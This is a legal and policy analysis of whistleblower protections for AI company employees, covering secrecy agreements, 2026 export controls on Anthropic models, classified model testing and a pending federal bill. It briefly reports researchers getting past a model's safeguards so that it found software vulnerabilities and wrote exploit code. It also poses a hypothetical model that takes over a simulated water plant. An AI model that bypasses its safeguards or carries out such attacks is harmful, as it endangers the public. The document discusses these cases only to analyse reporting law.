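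Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone from impeding a person's report to the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such a report breaks the rule.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers must describe the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does.

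| Rule | Which reports it protects from a secrecy agreement or lawsuit | Consequence for an employer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.203-19 | Waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract | The government may not use appropriated funds for the contract. |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations | The SEC can bring an enforcement case. |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Suspected violations of law that involve trade secrets | If it omits the notice, it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from the employee under the act. |

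Under the trade-secret rule, unlike the other two, an employee keeps her immunity even if her employer never tells her about it. This is sensible because the employer cannot remove her protection by using the wrong form. But none of the three rules clearly covers an engineer who reports that her company is about to lawfully release a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and company policies

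In May 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold write that the agreements would have essentially barred former staff from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but Bullock and Arnold point out that other AI companies could still propose similar ones.

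That July, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), they mainly alleged that the company's agreements contained onerous nondisparagement clauses, made employees give up payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required the company's consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities. The employees argued that these terms violated Rule 21F-17. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop disclosures to regulators. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

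The complaint also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments, an argument meant to bring AI safety within the SEC's remit. Wilson and colleagues point out that this approach is weak because a company that had made no such commitments could build an equally dangerous model, and its employees would have nothing to report to the SEC.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in late 2025, criticises the policy for giving little detail about how the company would protect employees. It also reports that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. An employee might reasonably wonder whether the lawyer receiving her report would put the company's interests before hers.

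Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when Transformer's article appeared. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, welcomed the decision to publish and said he would look for a commitment to release statistics on how employees used the channel and what happened to their reports. OpenAI had made no such commitment. These statistics would help employees judge whether a channel works. The unreleased review of reprisal claims could have done the same for intelligence staff. Either company can revise its policy, so an employee should check the current text before relying on it.

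### A sample clause for an AI employment contract

Copying the government's statement into an AI contract would achieve little, because it preserves only rights that already exist. Until Congress passes one of the pending bills that would protect AI employees, the contract has to create some of those protections. A lawyer would need to adapt the following example clause to state law.

> 1\. No agreement, policy or instruction of the Company prevents you from making a protected report. You do not need the Company's permission to make one, and you do not have to tell the Company about it. If any other term conflicts with this clause, this clause prevails.

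This is the main paragraph of the anti-gag statement. It mentions instructions because a manager can silence staff with an email as easily as with a contract. It also rules out the kind of consent requirement alleged in the SEC complaint.

An order that President Trump signed on 20 November 2026 makes the required whistleblower wording more useful for government contractors. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors must now notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. The order does not address employees, but a nervous manager might think it requires employees to clear their own contacts with Congress.

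> 2\. A report is protected if you reasonably believe it shows (a) a violation of law; (b) a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law; or (c) a seriously misleading statement by the Company about the safety or security of its AI systems.

Part (b) covers conduct that is dangerous but lawful, and part (c) means an employee does not have to present a safety problem as a fraud on investors. The words "substantial and specific" exclude a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly. They may also exclude some early warnings, where an employee has seen a worrying result but cannot yet say what harm would follow.

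> 3\. You may make a protected report to the independent director named in Schedule A, to a government agency or inspector general responsible for the subject, to a member or committee of Congress, or to your own lawyer. You may report to any of them first.

The internal recipient is a director because the company's lawyers and managers may have a conflict of interest. The wording names Congress because, as Wilson and colleagues note, OpenAI's assurance about disclosures to law enforcement did not seem to cover disclosures to Congress.

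> 4\. Share only the confidential information that the recipient needs to understand and check your report. Do not copy or send model weights, passwords or working attack tools. Tell the recipient where they are instead. If you follow this clause, the Company will not sue you for disclosing its confidential information. You may also have immunity under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) when you disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or in a court document filed under seal.

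The last sentence gives the notice that trade-secret law requires. The company's promise not to sue is broader than the statutory immunity because it also covers reports of dangers that are not illegal.

> 5\. The Company cannot waive the government's export controls. Before you share export-controlled information with anyone, including your lawyer, make sure that they may lawfully receive it where they are. If you are unsure, describe your concern without the controlled technical details.

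An engineer could follow every other part of the contract and still break export law by emailing test data to a lawyer who is a foreign national. She could instead tell the lawyer that a test revealed a serious danger and that managers ignored it, without explaining how the model carried out the attack.

> 6\. This agreement does not authorise you to disclose, remove or keep classified information. You may report it only to someone whom the law allows to receive it, such as an intelligence inspector general, and you must follow the applicable security rules. The Company will treat any such lawful report as a protected report. "Classified information" includes unmarked information only if you know, or have good reason to believe, that it is classified or that an official is deciding whether to classify it. Before you begin classified work, the Company will tell you in writing, as far as security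 rules permit, which inspector general you can contact.

The definition follows the narrower wording that Judge Gasch accepted in 1988, so employees do not have to guess what the government might classify later. The warning against keeping documents reflects Thomas Drake's prosecution. The inspector general is the safest recipient to name because the 2024 provision covers even employees without the right clearance.

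> 7\. The Company will not dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise penalise you for making or preparing a protected report. If it does, it will pay your lost earnings, the value of any lost equity and your reasonable legal costs, and offer you your job back where practicable. You may bring a claim in court despite any arbitration agreement.

Without this paragraph, an employee might know her rights but have no good way to enforce them. The paragraph lets her go straight to court because official investigations can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation into a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. The phrase "where practicable" is included because the company cannot restore a security clearance if the government withdraws it.

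> 8\. This clause still applies after you leave. The Company will not make earned equity or severance pay depend on your giving up these rights, any government whistleblower award, or your freedom to criticise the Company using non-confidential information.

The final paragraph is a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. It lets former employees criticise the company in public but not publish its secrets.

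### Whether notices change anything

A notice in a contract may do little for an employee who expects her employer to punish her anyway. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels.

But another employee in the survey did not know government channels existed, and thought using them would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. A notice would have easily corrected that mistake. The quotations come from advocates of new legislation and do not show how common either problem is, but they suggest that misunderstanding the law, as well as distrusting it, can keep employees silent.

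A notice therefore seems worth having, but the remedy in paragraph 7 matters more, and it is the part a company is least likely to offer voluntarily. Even with it, an employee would have to pay for a lawsuit before she could recover her costs, and proving why a manager passed her over for promotion would be no easier than it is for intelligence staff.

### Whether a carve-out endangers secrets

Companies could object that a clause like this gives employees an excuse to reveal valuable technology. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of danger may not itself be a trade secret, and that there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. The second point is weaker because past cases may be a poor guide for AI companies, which hold unusually valuable secrets. A competitor could gain more from one copy of a model's weights than from years of ordinary business documents.

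It is better to limit what an employee may send and who may receive it, as paragraphs 3 and 4 do. Some risk remains, since hackers can break into a government agency and a member of Congress can make a secret public. A company could reduce that risk further by offering to show investigators sensitive files on its own premises, as long as the employee did not have to ask the company to arrange this.

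Because of these limits, the sample clause would not protect an AI employee who gave confidential test results to a reporter, as MacLean did with the air marshals' plan, even if every recipient listed in paragraph 3 had already ignored her.

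## The 2026 export controls and classified testing of frontier models

The sample contract clause leaves government restrictions in place, and AI developers faced two new kinds within ten days in June 2026. President Trump ordered a classified process for testing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department put export controls on two models that Anthropic had just released.

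### The order of 2 June

The White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA uses the benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

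Officials share the classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may therefore learn little about how officials evaluated their models, and will find it hard to challenge a designation. An engineer who knows that her company's own tests went badly could remain unaware that the NSA's tests had worse results.

Section 3 of the order, which creates the testing system, says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But this limit applies only to section 3, and the Commerce Department used its separate powers under export law ten days later.

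### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any destination or any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users'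 nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence where the published rules don't require one. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

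The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Kessler said the government had made its own assessment. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request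 to withdraw the models voluntarily.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw. But outsiders with access to the report could repeat its comparison on other companies' models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had stronger evidence than the Amazon report.

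Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. A letter of 26 June allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On paper, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could therefore work on Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

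The withdrawal was conditional. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the final paragraph of Lutnick's letter, in which Commerce reserves the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm says the specific terms remain undisclosed. An Anthropic employee who suspected a breach might therefore be unable to check the company's conduct against the text of its commitments.

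The episode also makes participation in the framework look less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the order. In late June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations. If developers feel they have to take part, more of their staff are likely to encounter classified tests.

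Congress knew little about any of this. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They also offered a classified meeting. An Anthropic engineer who had worked on the Amazon report could have answered some of those questions, but would first have had to consider her confidentiality agreement.

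She would also have had to consider what officials might do with her answer. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the flaw, and within days two products were offline worldwide. An employee who reports a similar flaw cannot control whether the government quietly asks for a fix or orders her employer's main product shut down. Her employer will know that too, which gives it a stronger motive to discourage or punish such reports.

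### When sharing model information counts as an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". The regulations' definition of "foreign person" excludes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. An engineer's Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but would stop being one after getting a green card.

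It is doubtful that Lutnick's letter fitted these rules, because most of Anthropic's customers never receive any technology in the usual sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three opinions the export bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some members think the bureau lacks that power now.

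The government's best argument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of the technology, access starts to resemble a slow transfer. Harvard Law Review responds that the bureau has said potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

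No court seems to have resolved the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

The government has a stronger case for controlling model weights, since anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded and Mayer Brown describes it as unenforced, but neither treats it as a current restriction. Without it, no general rule specified which models needed a licence, and the Commerce Department wrote only to Anthropic.

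But a whistleblower would usually want to share a test result rather than the model itself. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention information about them. A sentence such as "Fable 5 took over the simulated power station" would not help anyone build or run Fable 5, so telling a foreign colleague seems unlikely to release the model's technology.

The full record of the test is riskier to share. Harvard Law Review discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual outputs could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop another controlled item. If he is right, a log containing working attack code might need a licence even when a summary of the same test does not. The regulations also separately control some technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exception for vulnerability disclosure.

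### Whether the testing framework is classified

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August. A White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but would not describe the contents. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. The framework was still confidential in September, and neither officials nor companies had to release results or say who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

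At first the framework seemed to be unclassified but unpublished. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported that the benchmarking was classified but the framework was not. A spokesperson had dismissed the demand to release the framework, saying in effect that the government does not have to share everything that is unclassified.

The government's position in court is different. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, reported. It later narrowed its request to four things:

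- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created;
- the names of the "trusted partners";
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government is withholding under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the act. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

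So the government now claims that at least part of the framework is classified. This need not contradict the spokesperson's earlier remark. Officials may have classified only a few paragraphs and be relying on the other two exemptions for the rest. They may also have classified the document after the remark, since Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official approves the decision for that specific document. Or the spokesperson may have been wrong.

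The index deserves more weight than a remark to the press because the government has to defend it before a judge. But an agency's claim that a document is classified does not prove it was classified properly, and as of 6 November the government was still withholding everything. It is therefore unsettled whether the framework is classified, and if so, how much of it.

An AI company employee who has seen the framework cannot wait for a ruling, so her best guide is the marking on her own copy. If it is marked classified, she should treat it as classified even if she has read that it is not. If it is unmarked, she should ask an authorised official before describing it to anyone outside the group that received it.

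### Other ways private information can become a government secret

The 2009 executive order limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. The order defines "control" as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. Commerce's power to require an export licence for Fable 5 therefore does not let officials classify Anthropic's weights.

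A company's information can still become classified if the company produces it for the government, for instance by running tests under an NSA contract.

Two older laws cover information that the government neither owns nor produced. The first is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office can show patent applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year. It can renew the order. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The owner can claim compensation for damage the order causes.

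This law could cover a new training method or a chip design, but it gives the government little power over most of what AI companies keep secret. It depends on a patent application, and a company can keep a method as a trade secret instead of filing one. The law also does not cover worrying test results, because they are not inventions.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it falls into the category as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government has argued that this applies even to information that private citizens produce from public sources.

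The government tested that argument in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Others then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on whether the law can constitutionally cover privately generated information.

For AI companies, the act matters mainly when they test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Suppose a tester asks a model for help designing a warhead and it produces an accurate, unpublished technical detail. On the government's theory, the log of that conversation contains Restricted Data, even if nobody at the company has a clearance or government ties. The tester should stop circulating the log and contact the Energy Department. But the act covers only nuclear information. A model's skill at breaking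 into computers or designing viruses is not born secret, however dangerous it is, unless Congress passes a new law.

### One test result under three kinds of secrecy

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tests an unreleased model against a simulated water-treatment plant. The model takes control of the plant in 14 of 20 attempts with the planned safeguards switched on. Her managers decide to release the model in three weeks anyway. She has a one-page summary of the result and a full log, which includes the prompts and the attack code. She is a US citizen, and her closest colleague on the project is a Canadian on a temporary work visa.

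The table shows whom she could tell. It assumes that everyone she speaks to except the British official is in the United States, and that everyone except him and her colleague is a US citizen. The middle column covers only the export rules, which apply in addition to the company's confidentiality rules.

| Recipient | Trade secret: the company's result | Export-controlled: technical details in the log | Classified: the NSA's result from a similar test |
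|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian colleague | Yes, if he needs it for his work | Only with a licence or an exemption | No, except in rare cases |
| A company director | Yes, through an internal channel | Yes | Only if cleared and with a need to know |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Yes | Only if authorised to receive it |
| A US inspector general | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Yes | Yes, if it is an intelligence inspector general and she follows the security rules |
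| A member of Congress | Probably, on the same terms | Yes | Not directly |
| An official at Britain's AI Security Institute | Only with the company's permission | Only with a licence or an exemption | Only if the US government has authorised it |

### If the result is a trade secret

Trade-secret law does not distinguish by nationality. The engineer can discuss the whole log with her Canadian colleague if he works on the model, and she can take it to the company's safety team or its board.

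Her difficulty begins when she goes outside the company. The federal immunity from trade-secret claims covers only confidential reports of a suspected violation of law. If the company has told the government that the safeguards stop these attacks, she may well have a violation to report, since lying to federal officials can be a crime. If it has made no claims to anyone and just plans to release a dangerous model, the immunity may not apply. In California, SB 53 might protect her job if the danger is large enough.

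Going to a newspaper would be riskier. The company could dismiss her and sue for breach of contract. Prosecutors would be less likely to charge her with stealing a trade secret, because the main federal offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner.

### If the result is export-controlled

Suppose Commerce sends her company an "is informed" letter that covers both the model and technical information about it. This letter would be broader than the one sent to Anthropic. The engineer would then need a licence or an exemption before showing her Canadian colleague any new controlled details, even if he had helped write the test. Explaining the attack code to him in conversation would count as a release, as would emailing it. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

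She could probably still tell him that the model took over the plant in 14 of 20 attempts. A colleague with a green card could read the whole log. Commerce could also write an exemption into the letter, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff and Mythos 5 on 26 June. But "is informed" letters are private, so she may not know what hers covers unless the company's export lawyers tell her. If those lawyers also approved the release, she may hesitate to ask.

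The controls can also make it harder to check whether she is right. If her colleague is the only other person who understands the test, he may need a licence to repeat it. Without one, she would have to report a result that nobody else on the team has confirmed.

The export rules contain no general exemption for whistleblowers, but reports to the US government mostly do not need one. Telling an American official in Washington is not an export, and neither is telling a member of Congress or a congressional aide who is in the United States and is not a foreign national. Lutnick's letter also restricted "transfer (in-country)", but the regulations use that phrase for a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it would not cover a conversation on Capitol Hill.

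If she sends the log abroad, she may be able to use the regulations' licence exception for many exports to US government agencies and their personnel. The exception could cover an official at an embassy, but it was written with agencies in mind, and it is less clear whether it covers a congressional delegation travelling overseas. She can avoid the question by waiting until the delegation returns.

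Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so its staff might understand her concern better than almost anyone in Congress. But sending them the controlled log would be an export, even though Britain is an ally, and she would need a licence unless an exception applied.

None of this counts as permission from her employer. The log is still a company secret after Commerce restricts it, so the trade-secret rules still apply. The export rules also do not protect her from dismissal if she makes a lawful report.

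### If the result is part of a classified test

Finally, suppose the company lends the model to the government. The NSA runs a similar test, classifies the result, and shares it with the engineer, who has a clearance. The NSA's result is worse than hers.

She cannot tell her Canadian colleague the government's result. The colleague with the green card usually cannot know it either, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have special expertise. She may not even be able to tell her chief executive, who could be about to approve the release without knowing the result. If she gives it to someone who isn't authorized to receive it, she could lose her clearance and face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison.

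The company's own result is still unclassified after the NSA's test, so she can still tell her colleague that the model took over the plant in 14 of 20 attempts. But she should not add that the government found the same problem, or hint at it by saying that she is much more worried than she was last week. Keeping a dated copy of the company's summary in the company's files would help her prove where the figure came from.

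The 2024 provision lets her take the classified result to an intelligence inspector general. But she can send it on to Congress as an urgent concern only if her company has an intelligence contract and the inspector general decides that the matter involves an "intelligence activity". The NSA also defends government networks, and an official could argue that testing commercial software for cyber risks is part of that work, not intelligence.

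Her safest first report might therefore leave out the NSA's result. Subject to the trade-secret rules, she could give the company's own finding to a US inspector general or a congressional committee and suggest that they ask the government for the results of any tests of the same model. The existence of a particular test may itself be classified, so she should ask an intelligence inspector general how to word that suggestion before she speaks to anyone else.

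## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and rival bills

The export and secrecy laws would not stop the engineer in the water-plant example from describing her company's own test result to a US official. But if the planned release is legal and her company has no government contract, no federal whistleblower law clearly prohibits the company from firing her for the report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would prohibit that. The bill was still pending in November 2026, and it does not mention classified or export-controlled information.

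### Who would have protection

The US Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, so a freelance tester paid by a developer would qualify. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the bill.

An "employer" is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, whether or not they build AI or hold a government contract. An engineer at a developer with no federal customers would therefore have the same protection as one at an NSA contractor, and so would a nurse at a private hospital that uses AI to read X-rays.

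People who test models for outside organisations are in a weaker position. Developers often let independent evaluators examine a model before release, sometimes without paying them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that the developer does not employ these evaluators, so the bill would not restrain it. The evaluators' own organisation could not dismiss them for making a report, but the developer could cut off the organisation's access to its models, and the evaluators might lose their jobs anyway. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

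### Which reports count

The bill protects reports about "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". A vulnerability is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. If an engineer found that any contractor could download her company's newest model weights without approval, she could report it even if nobody had tried to steal them.

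An AI violation is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, or happens during it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first part is very broad. If a restaurant owner uses a chatbot to invent invoices for a tax return, a bookkeeper who reports the fraud could claim to be an AI whistleblower. A company could reasonably object that this has little to do with AI safety. But the breadth is useful at an AI developer, where an engineer could report that her company had let foreign customers use a model without a required export licence.

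The second part covers dangerous but lawful conduct. The water-plant engineer could plausibly argue that her managers had failed to respond appropriately to the test, without having to identify a law they had broken.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's wording on the employer's response because they consider such wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. This somewhat overstates the employee's burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" is a violation. She could make a reasonable mistake about the danger or the response and still be protected.

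The wording causes more trouble for an early warning. If the engineer tells her manager about the result an hour after the test, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect only a second report, made after managers ignored the first. A court might reject that odd reading, but deleting the words would be safer.

### Who may receive a report

The bill protects an employee who reports misconduct to the Attorney General, the "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She may also report to her supervisor or to anyone working for her employer whom she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. She can approach any of them first. The bill also protects her if she testifies or helps with an official investigation, but not if she goes to the press.

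The rules on internal reports are also a problem for outside evaluators. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault would naturally tell the developer first, but this would not count as a protected internal report because the developer's staff do not work for her employer.

### Classified and export-controlled information

The bill protects an employee only for a "lawful act". It contains no procedure or exception for classified or export-controlled information, so other laws determine whether she may disclose it.

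Suppose the engineer also knows the NSA's classified result, which is worse than her company's. If she gives it to an uncleared official at a regulator, or describes it to an uncleared aide in her senator's office, she has probably broken the law, and the bill would not protect her job. The reasonable-belief test would not help, because it applies to whether the conduct she reports is a violation, not to whether the listener has a clearance. The words "any Member of Congress" don't authorise every member to receive classified information.

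She could lawfully take the result to an intelligence inspector general under the 2024 provision on classified disclosures, but the bill does not name inspectors general among its recipients. Her lawyer could argue that an inspector general's office counts as a law enforcement agency because it investigates crimes, and her company could dispute that. The NSA, which runs the classified tests, is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. The Attorney General and the FBI qualify and have cleared staff, but she would have to find someone there who was authorised to receive this result.

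The engineer could therefore avoid prosecution by reporting to an intelligence inspector general and still lose her job. The 2018 amendment might protect her if her company had an intelligence contract. Otherwise, her protection would depend on a disputed reading of "law enforcement agency". Congress could solve this part of the problem by adding inspectors general to the list.

The export rules would mainly affect internal reports. If the engineer's supervisor were a Canadian on a temporary work visa, sending him the controlled log without a licence would be unlawful, even though the bill protects reports to supervisors.

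The word "lawful" may also exclude some disclosures of ordinary trade secrets. If the engineer gave a regulator the log to report a danger that broke no law, the federal immunity for trade-secret disclosures might not apply, and her company could argue that the disclosure was not lawful.

The whistleblower would have a good reply, because Congress would be unlikely to protect reports of dangers that break no law and then withdraw that protection whenever a report contained company information. But S. 1792 itself gives her no immunity, so a court would have to decide whether to accept the argument.

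### Complaints and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation would have a much stronger remedy than intelligence staff do:

1. She complains to the Secretary of Labor under a procedure that already exists for aviation workers. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company can then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.
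2. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, provided that she did not cause the delay in bad faith.
3. If she wins, her remedy includes reinstatement with her former seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal costs.

An intelligence agency accused of retaliation only has to show that it would more likely than not have acted the same way without the disclosure. The agency's head can usually decline to follow a recommended remedy, whereas an AI company would have to obey a court's order.

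The bill's time limits need redrafting. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Read literally, this bars her from suing as soon as either period ends. Gitau and colleagues interpret the bill as letting her sue until the later of the two deadlines, though it does not say so. A separate ten-year limit supports their interpretation, because it would have no effect if nobody could sue after six.

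An employee would be unwise to rely on any of these periods, because she has to complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the aviation procedure gives her only 90 days to file the complaint.

The bill also does not address security clearances. If the engineer lost her job because she had lost her clearance, a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's Raytheon decision might keep her claim from reaching a jury.

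### Confidentiality agreements and arbitration

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive an employee's rights under the bill, and an employer could not force her into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief. An exit agreement like OpenAI's therefore could not take away a former employee's protection for reporting a danger to Congress.

Under the bill, a company could keep issuing nondisclosure agreements that it cannot enforce. The bill does not require the anti-gag statement that government nondisclosure agreements contain, so an employee whose contract forbids all disclosure might think it is binding. Gitau and colleagues recommend a rule modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits employers from impeding reports. That would help employees who never ask a lawyer whether their contract is enforceable.

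### The case for the bill and the objections

The sponsors argue that restrictive agreements are keeping information from the government. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's office describes the agreements' "chilling effect" on current and former employees. It also announced that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had come to him because "things aren't right", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Senator*. In a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public.

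The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. His case shows how much pressure a company can apply, but not how many other employees kept quiet.

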